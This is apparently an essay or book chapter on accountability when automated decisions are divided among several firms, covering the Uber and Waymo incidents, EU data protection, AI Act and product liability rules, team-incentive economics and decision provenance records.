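A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which people wrongly hold a human responsible who had limited control over an automated system. The nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. In *Moral crumple zones*, a post on the blog Memex, a newspaper columnist compares Uber's safety driver with the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France plane, two cases Elish had discussed.

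Much of the Tempe evidence fits this description. Uber gave one person a monotonous task that people are known to perform badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed her lapse, and seldom checked whether she was paying attention. It designed the software to rely on her in situations where the software would not brake, and the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact. The criminal case concerned only her conduct.

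There is also a serious case for holding Vasquez responsible. Other people on the road depended on her to do the job she had accepted. Unlike an operator facing a confusing control panel, she could have prevented the crash simply by pressing the brake, which would have disengaged the software immediately. Uber had trained her to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks and had told her not to use a phone. Her account began streaming the programme at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom during that evening's drive cannot explain why she started it, although dozens of uneventful drives may have convinced her that watching was safe.

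Elish's concept fits how punishment was distributed in this case better than it fits Vasquez's own conduct. She had limited control over the software's errors but considerable control over whether she watched the road. Holding her responsible was not in itself a mistake, but it does not reduce Uber's responsibility, because the company had already caught other operators using their phones and could have expected it to happen again. Under Dennis Thompson's approach to the problem of many hands, the managers who accepted that risk would have to answer for it personally, so someone would first have to identify them.

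### A robotaxi and a school bus in 2026

Robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but a person far away may still take part in a decision. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car stopped, as the law requires. It then prompted a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

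These details come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account published seven weeks later. The investigators had video of the incident and the wording of the prompt and the reply. The bus also carried its own cameras to film drivers who fail to stop. Waymo and the Austin school district are parties to the investigation. The kind of evidence that let investigators reconstruct the Tempe crash is therefore still available, and some of it comes from cameras that the car's operator does not control.

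The NTSB had not determined a cause when it released this account. Two days later, School Bus Fleet (2026), a trade magazine, published an article headlined *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing*. The assistant's answer was certainly wrong, but the headline presents the nearest human's mistake as the finding of an investigation that had barely begun.

A single wrong answer is unlikely to explain the wider pattern. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to correct how their software behaved around school buses. In November 2026, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo said it had installed the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

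In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. To reconstruct the January incident fully, the investigators would have to establish what the assistant in Michigan could see, how long the assistant had to answer, and why the software let a "No" override whatever had made the car stop.

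## How European law treats a decision divided between firms

After the Tempe crash, a public agency gathered evidence from every organization involved. When a bank or an employer turns someone down, there is usually no such investigation, so the applicant depends on the information they can legally request and the records companies must keep. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The AI Act will require companies to keep some records. A new Product Liability Directive helps people injured by a product who cannot prove exactly what went wrong.

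### A score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells companies estimates of how likely people are to pay what they owe. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

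Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Under Article 15, a person subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand this information from SCHUFA. She could demand it from the lender, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

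The Court of Justice of the European Union called this a "lacuna in legal protection" in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. An agency in SCHUFA's position must therefore explain its scores, and may produce them only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies.

The ruling gives applicants a right against the company that knows how the score was produced, but that company may not know how the rest of the decision was made. For example, a credit agency can explain why someone scored 60, but not why the lender required 65. The applicant may have to ask both companies and combine their answers.

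The ruling also depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, and the Court of Justice relied on that finding, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out. If a lender instead averaged the scores of four agencies and automatically refused anyone below a limit, perhaps no single score would be important enough to count as a decision. The lender would have made a decision but could not explain the four scores, so the gap that the Court closed for one lender and one agency would reopen.

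OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, more than five years before the ruling. By then, SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score. Anyone who wants both an explanation and a correction is better off getting the explanation first, because a correction can destroy the evidence.

### An explanation of what actually happened

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed her credit standing was very good and so, if genuine, could not explain the refusal.

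An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that CK was entitled to a better explanation, or at least to adequate reasons for refusing one. Dun & Bradstreet gave her nothing more, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling said it was satisfied. She went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to determine what the company should disclose. The expert's list included her personal data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

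In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Sending a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either to challenge the decision. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell them how far a change in those data would have altered the result.

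The words "actually applied" make this close to a right to have the decision reconstructed. A general description of how Dun & Bradstreet scores people would not be enough. If the Austrian court confirmed that the company had used a different profile for the refusal, CK could demand that profile and an explanation of why it differed from the score she had received.

The loan example from the beginning shows how much this kind of explanation can reveal. If the broker had listed a missed payment, the lender could tell the applicant that she would have scored 60 without it and been approved, so she would know to contact the broker. If a manager had raised the threshold to 65, the lender could truthfully tell her that an income of €3,250 would have been enough. She could work out the new threshold from the published formula, but most lenders do not publish their formulas. The threshold is not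 personal data, so an explanation that only varies her data need not mention it, though the broader duty to explain the procedure should cover it.

Either answer depends on records of the inputs and threshold, and the judgment does not say how long a company must keep them.

The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. This is a good remedy for withheld records, since someone other than the company examines them. It helps less with checking that the records are accurate, because the authority or court has the task of deciding what to disclose and may have no way of telling whether the formula it receives is the one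 the company used at the time.

### What companies will have to record

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets more specific duties about records. Most of them apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, scoring credit and assessing claims for public benefits. The Act generally does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. It would therefore probably not cover a European version of Robodebt's income averaging or the lender's formula, although the GDPR would apply to both.

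The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

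| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| **12** | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| **13** | Provider | Give deployers instructions, including the system's limitations and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs |
| **19 and 26(6)** | Provider and deployer | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
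| **25(2)** | Original provider | Help a company that has taken over the role of provider |
| **25(4)** | Provider and component supplier | Agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier will give |
| **26(11)** | Deployer | Tell people that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them |
| **86** | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

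Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because it was not among the postponed provisions (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its practical effect is uncertain for now, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. But it puts the duty to explain on the deployer. This partly recreates the problem in the SCHUFA case, where the lender had to explain a score it had not calculated. Article 86 requires less than the GDPR does, so a deployer may be able to comply without understanding the score.

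Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Hiring software changes often, so many products will probably lose the exemption, but companies will have an incentive to describe each change as minor. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't significantly changed. A benefits office like the one in the Dutch scandal could therefore use an older risk model until then without meeting these duties.

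### A nurse, a hospital and two software companies

Suppose a nurse applies for a hospital job in March 2028. The hospital uses ranking software that its provider first sold that January, so no exemption applies. The software includes a résumé parser from another supplier. The nurse has eight years of experience, but her résumé has two columns and the parser reads only her most recent job, so it records only two years. The ranking software awards two points per year of experience and gives her a score of 58. With all eight years counted, she would have scored 70.

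The hospital normally reads every application with at least 55 points. That week there are too many applications, so a recruiter raises the minimum to 60. Nobody opens the nurse's application, and she receives a standard rejection. The hospital would have read her application if either the parser's mistake had been corrected or the minimum had stayed at 55.

| Part of the pathway | Does the AI Act require a record? |
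|---|---|
| The résumé as she uploaded it | No specific duty to keep it |
| The parser's version and its reading of "two years" | Only if the ranking software has to log it or the supplier's contract requires it |
| The ranking software's version and the score of 58 | Probably, but the Act does not list what a hiring log must contain |
| The limit of 60 | Uncertain if the recruiter sets it in the ranking software; no if she sets it elsewhere |
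| The recruiter's reason for raising the limit | No specific duty to record it |
| A common reference number for the companies' records | No |

Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but leaves most of the details open. It is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, whose logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who checked the result. It has no similar list for hiring systems.

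The parser's supplier may not have to keep logs. Under Article 6(3), an AI system can fall outside the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural task. The Act's example is turning unstructured data into structured data, which is a fair description of what a résumé parser does. The supplier would still need a written agreement with the ranking company under Article 25(4), but that agreement is meant to help the ranking company meet its own obligations. It could cover accuracy tests and technical support without requiring anyone to save what the parser extracted from an individual résumé.

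The recruiter's part can also easily go unrecorded. Article 26(2) requires the hospital to assign competent people to oversee the system. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, companies often assume that an organizational chart proves they have done this. The article recommends naming the reviewer, defining when that person must intervene and recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A recruiter who changes a limit on a busy day might not appear even in those records, because the system would be working normally.

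The nurse might also learn too late that a less experienced colleague got an interview. If she finds out in October, the six-month minimum for keeping logs would have ended in September. The companies could already have deleted them, unless a longer period was appropriate to the system's purpose or another law required one. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator could still find out how the ranking software was supposed to work, but perhaps not what it did with her application.

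If she asks for an explanation under Article 86, the hospital can truthfully reply that the software scored applicants on experience and qualifications, that she scored 58, and that the hospital read applications scoring 60 or more. This explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not reveal the parser's mistake.

The nurse may do better to ask under the GDPR for a copy of her personal data. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a profile a company had generated about someone as data that the person can access. By the same reasoning, she could ask for the extracted fields. If the hospital or one of its suppliers had stored them, she would find "experience: two years" and recognize the mistake at once, without knowing anything about the ranking model.

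### When a customer becomes the provider

In the nurse's case, everyone keeps the same role, but roles can change. Under Article 25(1), another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* explains. A company also becomes the provider if it makes an ordinary AI system high-risk by changing its purpose. If the hospital retrained the ranking software on its own past appointments, it might therefore take over the provider's duties, including logging and documentation.

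The original provider would then have to help. The European Union made this duty more specific in 2026. Where relevant, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing.

The original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppose the hospital replaces its ranking software with a general-purpose chatbot, although the chatbot's terms forbid using it to rank résumés. The hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring system, and under Article 25(2) the chatbot company does not have to help it. This protects companies from duties they never agreed to take on, but it also means that the organization responsible for applicants' records may know very little about the system that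 produced them.

### Compensation without a full reconstruction

The new Product Liability Directive treats missing information differently. It makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if they were not negligent, and it expressly includes software. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

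Suppose a company sells an insulin pump with a glucose sensor from one supplier and dosing software from another. The pump gives a patient too much insulin, and she loses consciousness and is badly hurt. The sensor may have misread her blood sugar, the software may have miscalculated the dose, or the pump may have delivered more than the software specified. Or she may have recorded a much larger meal in the pump than she went on to eat.

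The patient does not need to know which of the first three possibilities happened. The pump would be defective in each case, and its manufacturer is liable for the whole product. The supplier of a defective component can be liable too, and she can claim the full amount from either. She only has to deal with the fourth possibility, that the pump was working properly and she entered the wrong meal.

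If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, Article 9 lets the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from existing records, which could include combining dispersed logs. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. If a supplier holds the logs, the parties may still dispute whether they are at the manufacturer's disposal, much as parties in the United States disputed Workday's control over its customers' data.

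Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in normal use. According to the Directive's introduction, those safety rules include any legal requirement to equip a product to log its operation. Leaving out a required log can therefore trigger the presumption.

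Another presumption applies when the manufacturer has disclosed what it has but technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult. The patient does not have to explain how the AI works to show this difficulty. She must then show only that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The Directive does not set a percentage for "likely", but this standard is considerably easier to meet than the usual one in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true.

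A presumption replaces reconstruction because it lets the court award compensation while all four histories remain possible. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for example with a log showing that the patient entered the wrong meal, so the company that could have kept a log bears the loss if there is none. Sometimes a manufacturer will have to pay compensation even though its pump worked perfectly. Engineers also won't learn from the judgment which part to repair. If the manufacturer tries to recover the money from a supplier, the two companies will have to argue under national law about which component failed, which again requires reconstructing what happened.

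The Directive would not help the nurse. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not qualify on their own, so most people wrongly refused by a lender or employer cannot use these presumptions.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have included discrimination in hiring. A court could have presumed that a company's breach of a relevant duty influenced the AI's output if the claimant proved the breach and the influence was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm. The nurse could perhaps have used the presumption to connect poor testing of the parser with her score of 58, but not to connect the score with her rejection. In February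 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Older discrimination law already contains a presumption for some job applicants. If they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In the Danfoss case of 1989, employees could not understand the pay system and women earned less on average, so the Court of Justice required the employer to show that the system was not discriminatory. In the Meister case of 2012, the Court held that a rejected applicant had no right to see the successful applicant's file, but that an employer's refusal to give any information could count as evidence against it. If the parser misreads résumés with two columns, these rules help the nurse only if such mistakes affect one protected group more than others.

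### Duties that companies may be unable to meet

Cobbe and colleagues warned in 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, that legal duties can fall on companies that lack the knowledge or control to carry them out. Large cloud companies run AI models on their own computers and offer smaller customers standard contracts, so a small hiring company that builds a product on such a model cannot insist that the cloud company keep different logs.

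Reed and colleagues made a similar argument in July 2026, after studying four systems of regulation. They gave three reasons why a business that uses AI may not know about a risk further up the supply chain. A supplier may keep the risk confidential, the supplier may not know about it either, or the risk may come from the interaction between several companies' technologies and appear only once someone uses the finished system. Written agreements can help with the first problem but can do little about the other two, because a supplier cannot pass on information it does not have.

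The final text of the Act addresses part of this criticism. The provider, not the hospital, has to design the logs and write the technical documentation, and component suppliers have duties under Article 25(4). *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, notes that this article extends cooperation to suppliers that do not operate a high-risk system themselves. It also finds that real chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. Choosing one company as the provider of the whole system is still defensible, because a regulator then knows where to start and the provider has a reason to choose suppliers that will cooperate.

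The amendments also strengthened the provider's position. They expressly added AI models to what the written agreement covers, and made breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a large company's worldwide turnover. A supplier that refuses to sign an agreement now risks a fine, but a small provider may still have to accept whatever terms a large supplier offers. The Act lets the EU's AI Office recommend model contract terms, though companies do not have to use them.

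Under the Act, a deployer must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, and the provider's duty has the same condition. This is fair to a hospital that cannot reach the parser supplier's servers, and it protects companies from the duties that Cobbe and colleagues worried about. But if the supplier is neither the provider nor the deployer of a high-risk system, and its contract does not mention logs, nobody has to keep the supplier's logs, and the nurse is left without that evidence.

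The amended Article 77 lets a body that enforces discrimination law ask the authority supervising AI products for documents, which that authority can obtain from the provider or deployer. This right covers documents that companies create or keep under the Act, so it would not cover a parser's output that nobody was required to save. Bodies that enforce discrimination law also keep any powers they have under other laws to question employers directly.

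The amendments give the AI Office an explicit power to order a company to retain all the data and documents needed for an investigation. The Office is exclusively responsible for certain systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms such as LinkedIn. Independent companies assembled the hospital's software, so a national authority would normally oversee it. The new power therefore applies mostly to companies that already hold much of the evidence.

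## Why complete records are rarely kept and what keeping them would take

Companies seldom keep records that would let an outsider trace one decision from start to finish, even where no contract or privacy rule prevents it. One reason is that a chain of firms usually works well without such records.

### What firms save by not knowing

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy exists only in scattered pieces, and that prices let people coordinate without collecting it. In his example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a profitable new use for the metal.

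A credit score, like a price, saves effort by reducing several possible histories to one number. A lender can act on a score of 50 without knowing whether the applicant missed a payment or a data team filled in a blank income field. But while a manufacturer can respond sensibly to a rise in the price of tin without knowing the cause, a refused applicant needs to know why her score was low to work out whom to challenge. Markets also correct wrong prices better than they correct wrong scores, because traders can profit from noticing a wrong price. Often only the applicant would gain from correcting a wrong score, and she may never see it.

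Cen and colleagues attribute the AI supply chain to the efficiency of specialization, because a firm that concentrates on one component develops practices suited to it. Most organizations also lack the large datasets, scarce expertise and computing power needed to build an advanced model, so they rent one and pay by the query. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the companies that rent out models make few if any checks on who their customers are or what they intend to do.

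A company that sells résumé parsers can serve thousands of employers without learning how any of them hires, and can improve its parser without consulting them. It would lose much of this advantage if it had to understand every customer's hiring process. But it doesn't need that understanding to keep useful records. It can save what its parser extracted from a résumé without knowing what the employer did next.

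### Judging each firm by the joint result

Without records of the separate steps, an employer might try to judge its suppliers by the final result. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz explained why this is difficult. If two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, the total weight does not show how much each contributed.

Alchian and Demsetz used the term "metering" for measuring contributions and matching rewards to them. An organization that meters badly will be less productive (Essential Scholars, 2023). In a passage quoted in Kling's *Alchian and Demsetz on Specialization and Firms*, they estimate that metering joint work is "more expensive by an order of magnitude" than metering work that people can do separately. Their solution is a central party that contracts with each team member and monitors the work, an arrangement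 they argued is the basis of the firm.

An employer that buys a parser from one company and ranking software from another is a central party of this kind, but it cannot watch its suppliers at work. Software is still easier to measure than physical work such as lifting, because the parser produces a result before the ranking software runs, and someone can save that result. The firms' contributions are therefore hard to tell apart partly because someone decided not to keep records.

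Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that clever profit-sharing cannot solve the problem either. Suppose n firms divide the value y of their joint product, and firm i receives the share sᵢ(y). For each firm to take as much care as would be best for the group, it must receive all the extra value that its care creates:

s₁′(y) = s₂′(y) = … = sₙ′(y) = 1

But if the firms divide exactly what they produce, their shares of any extra value must add up to that value:

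s₁′(y) + s₂′(y) + … + sₙ′(y) = 1

With two or more firms, the two conditions cannot both hold. Suppose three firms share their joint value equally, and one could spend 50 on better checks that would raise that value by 90. The group would gain 40, but the firm would receive only 30 of the extra value. It would lose 20, so it has no reason to make the checks.

Holmström's remedy is a group penalty, under which each firm loses the entire shortfall in value instead of a third of it. Suppose the three firms produce 300 when they all take care, and each receives 100. If one firm skips the checks, it saves 50, but the value falls by 90 and all three firms lose 90 each. Nobody has to find out which firm skipped them. The deductions total 270, so the 180 beyond the shortfall has to go to someone outside the group. If the firms shared it among themselves, they would undo the penalty.

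This result is important for organizational opacity because it shows that good incentives do not always require reconstruction. The European rules on defective products use a related idea when they make a manufacturer liable whichever component failed. But group penalties have limits:

- **Risk.** Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that the remedy does not generally work when members dislike risk. A small supplier may refuse to join a group in which another firm's mistake could ruin it.
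- **Visible failure.** Someone has to notice that the result was bad. An insulin overdose is obvious, but a wrongly rejected job applicant looks the same in an employer's figures as a rightly rejected one.
- **Known membership.** Nobody can penalize a supplier beyond the accountability horizon without first discovering that it exists.

Rasmusen also examined a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one when the result is poor. He began the article with Mark Twain's remark that France had few railway accidents because, when one happened, "somebody has to hang for it". Punishing people regardless of fault may encourage care, but it is hard to defend to those who were careful.

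Firms that deal with one another repeatedly can also use what *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) describes as self-enforcing bonuses. Each firm keeps its promises because it wants the relationship to continue. This could work between an employer and its main software supplier, but it is less likely to work between an employer and a data-labelling company four steps away.

Better measurement can also remove the need for group penalties. In *Joint Production in Teams*, Marco Battaglini considers teams whose output has several measurable dimensions. His condition implies that if three firms each make one choice, two separate measures are typically enough for an efficient scheme in which no money leaves the group. This may not apply to a chain in which early results do not depend on later firms. Still, it suggests that saving one more result can help a lot.

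### Who would pay for records that can be joined?

Suppose a data broker, a scoring company and a lender all contribute to each decision. For an investigator to be able to join their records, each firm must spend 40 on common reference numbers, storage and staff, and the records are useless unless all three take part. The joined records would be worth 10 to each firm, because they would help it find its own faults, and 150 to outsiders, mainly applicants and regulators.

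| | Benefit | Cost | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each firm** | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| **Three firms together** | 30 | 120 | −90 |
| **Outsiders** | 150 | 0 | +150 |
| **Everyone** | 180 | 120 | +60 |

The records are worth keeping overall, yet each firm loses 30 by taking part. Better cooperation among the firms would not help, because together they would still lose 90. Most of the value goes to people outside the contracts, whereas in Holmström's problem the team members receive the full value of their work but cannot divide it in a way that rewards care.

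Outsiders could in principle pay each firm slightly more than 30 to keep the records and still be better off. But the outsiders include thousands of applicants who do not know one another and mostly do not know that the broker exists. A regulator could instead fine firms that fail to keep the records. The fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it would have to be above 30, so if inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine must be above 300.

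An expected penalty just above 30 persuades a firm to keep records only if it expects the others to do so too. A firm that keeps records alone pays 40 and gets no benefit, so it would rather risk an expected penalty of 35. All three firms might then keep records, or none might, depending on what they expect of one another. If the expected penalty is above 40, each firm is better off keeping records whatever the others do.

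Records can also help people bring claims against the firm that keeps them. Suppose the broker expects good records to lead to successful claims costing it 25 on average. Its loss from taking part rises from 30 to 55, so the expected penalty must now exceed 55 to make taking part worthwhile. The overall gain from the records need not change, because the 25 goes to people the broker harmed. But the broker has a stronger reason to keep no records, and that reason is strongest for firms that make the most mistakes.

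Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) point out in *Decision Provenance* that records can clear a company by showing that it acted correctly. But if records cost 40 and would save a careful firm only 20 in disputes, the firm will not keep them, so missing records do not prove that a firm has something to hide. A legal presumption against companies without records is therefore easiest to justify when records are cheap.

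### Accident or design?

In the three-firm example, opacity arises even if nobody wants secrecy, because each firm declines to spend 40 to get 10. But some opacity is deliberate, and companies can produce it in several ways that look legitimate.

A company can claim that its scoring method is a trade secret, or include a contract term that forbids customers from sharing test results. It can also have lawyers direct sensitive tests, as Workday did with its bias testing. Trade secrecy lets a company benefit from its own work, confidentiality terms can protect applicants' personal details, and legal privilege lets a company seek honest advice. But the same practices also hide mistakes, and an outsider usually sees only the refusal to disclose.

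Dan Davies describes another form in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), which introduced the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that prevents the people affected by a decision from influencing whoever could change it. When an airline gives away a passenger's seat, for example, the passenger complains to a gate employee who must follow company policy. The manager who set the policy never meets the passenger. An accountability sink can exist without organizational opacity, since the policy may be published and the records complete. But the two often occur together, because an employee who cannot change a decision has little reason to find out how it was made.

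Cobbe and colleagues claim that AI providers arrange supply chains to limit their own legal responsibility. As evidence, they cite standard contracts that let providers change or withdraw a service at will while disclaiming liability for what happens when customers use it. In these contracts, many providers also describe themselves as merely processing data on the customer's instructions, even when they use the data to improve their own products. Cobbe and colleagues also cite the contracting out of tasks such as data labelling to countries where labour is cheaper and privacy or employment law is weaker.

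The contracts clearly have this effect, but they are weaker evidence that companies intend it. A company with a million customers would use standard terms even if it had no interest in avoiding blame, and it could not offer low prices while accepting unlimited liability for uses it knows nothing about. In Europe, the contract is also not always decisive. Cobbe and colleagues note that the Court of Justice of the European Union looks at who actually controls the processing of data, whatever the parties have written. But someone still has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate.

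In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, an earlier version of their article on opacity, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose a test that does not require proof of motive. They treat organizations that make important decisions as agents of the public, whose private interests may lead them to neglect the public's. Since outsiders cannot observe this directly, the test compares how often a system wrongly refuses people with how often it wrongly accepts them, and then compares these rates across social groups. A strong imbalance in either comparison triggers their rebuttable presumption in favour of disclosure.

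For example, suppose a lender's system refuses 200 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, but approves only 20 of every 1,000 who would not. The lender loses money on bad loans, whereas much of the harm from wrong refusals falls on applicants, so the lender may have tried to reduce only the errors that hurt its profits. The presumption would require the lender to explain the difference, and it might have a good defence, because one bad loan can cost more than several good ones earn.

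The organization could disclose different things to different audiences, for example by publishing its error rates but revealing its code only to a regulator. This weakens the usual objections that disclosure would help competitors or let applicants cheat, and makes it harder to refuse disclosure altogether.

The test is hard to apply for two reasons. Refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so nobody can count the 200 wrong refusals directly. And when several firms contribute to a decision, an imbalance in the final result does not show which firm's interests produced it. Finding out may require the joined records that the firms did not keep.

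Some kinds of evidence would help to distinguish accidental from deliberate opacity.

| Evidence | Suggests an accident | Suggests a deliberate choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Records kept for the firm's own use** | They are just as incomplete | The firm logs every query in order to bill for it, but not which model version answered |
| **Response to an offer to cover the cost** | The firm accepts | The firm still refuses |
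| **Response to confidential inspection** | The firm lets a regulator look | The firm refuses even a regulator |
| **Timing of deletion** | An existing schedule | Soon after a complaint |
| **Internal messages** | Nobody discussed the records | Managers discussed what the records might reveal |

The offer to cover the cost follows from the three-firm example. A firm that only wants to avoid a loss of 30 would accept a payment of 35, but a firm that also fears claims of 25 would not. None of these signs is conclusive. The Dutch tax administration deleted much of its fraud list after journalists started asking questions, but it appears to have misread a limit on keeping data. An arrangement can also begin by accident and survive because managers find it convenient. In the Robodebt case, the informal meetings without minutes could have been ordinary habit, but an email marked "DO NOT FORWARD"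 is evidence of a choice.

### Recording each decision as it happens

Researchers and regulators have proposed several kinds of record. They address different failures.

| Proposal | What it covers | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| **Provenance records** | The steps in one decision | Preventing lost records and linking dispersed ones |
| **Component inventories** | The parts of a product and their suppliers | Finding out who may hold dispersed records |
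| **Supply-chain maps** | Dealings between organizations | Finding suppliers beyond the accountability horizon |
| **System-level audits** | The results of many decisions | Detecting harmful patterns when individual cases cannot be reconstructed |

None of them can open withheld records without legal power or the holder's consent. They also cannot settle the undecided cases, in which everyone knows what happened but not how to divide the blame.

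Singh and colleagues' proposal, decision provenance, addresses organizational opacity most directly. A provenance record shows where data came from, what each system did with them, which organizations took part and what happened as a result. They suggest building on PROV, an existing web standard that describes such histories using things, activities and the people or organizations responsible. In the example of the nurse whose résumé a parser misread, the record would link the résumé, the parser's version, the extracted "two years" and the company that ran the parser.

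There are two main ways to collect this information. With disclosed provenance, programmers write code in an application to record particular events, often when data pass from one company to another. The records are small and relevant, but include only what the programmers thought to record. With observed provenance, the operating system or cloud platform records the data flows of every program running on it. This is less likely to miss a step, but it produces enormous, complicated records and normally covers only one company's environment. Singh and colleagues expect that most chains would need both.

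Records kept for disclosure would take up little storage, so storage alone is not a convincing reason to go without them. If each rejected application needed a 2-kilobyte record, the records for the 1.1 billion rejections that Workday reported would take up 2.2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Most of the cost would come from agreeing on a format, changing old software, protecting personal data and answering the claims that the records made possible. Singh and colleagues describe these problems but do not estimate the cost of solving them.

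Companies could keep these records without a central database if each stored its own, together with the reference numbers its immediate supplier and customer used for the same case. An investigator could then follow the numbers from company to company, but could not trace the case past a company that had no records. European food law has similarly required food businesses to be able to identify their immediate suppliers and business customers since 2005.

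Investigators would also have to trust records written by companies that may be liable for what the records show. A company could calculate a short digital fingerprint of each day's log and deposit it with an outside body. If anyone later changed the log, the fingerprint would no longer match, but a match would not prove that the original entries were true.

The most serious omission is human reasoning. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, software cannot observe what an employee intended, so someone has to write it down. A provenance record could show that a recruiter raised the minimum score from 55 to 60 at 10:14 on a Tuesday, but not whether she wanted to reduce her workload, thought the applicants were unusually good or was following her manager's instructions.

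### Finding out who is involved

A component inventory is a list of the parts in a product, with their versions and suppliers. Such inventories are well established in software security. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs used to write their logs. Many companies struggled to find out whether they were affected, because Log4j was often hidden inside software they had bought. An inventory would have let them search for it by name.

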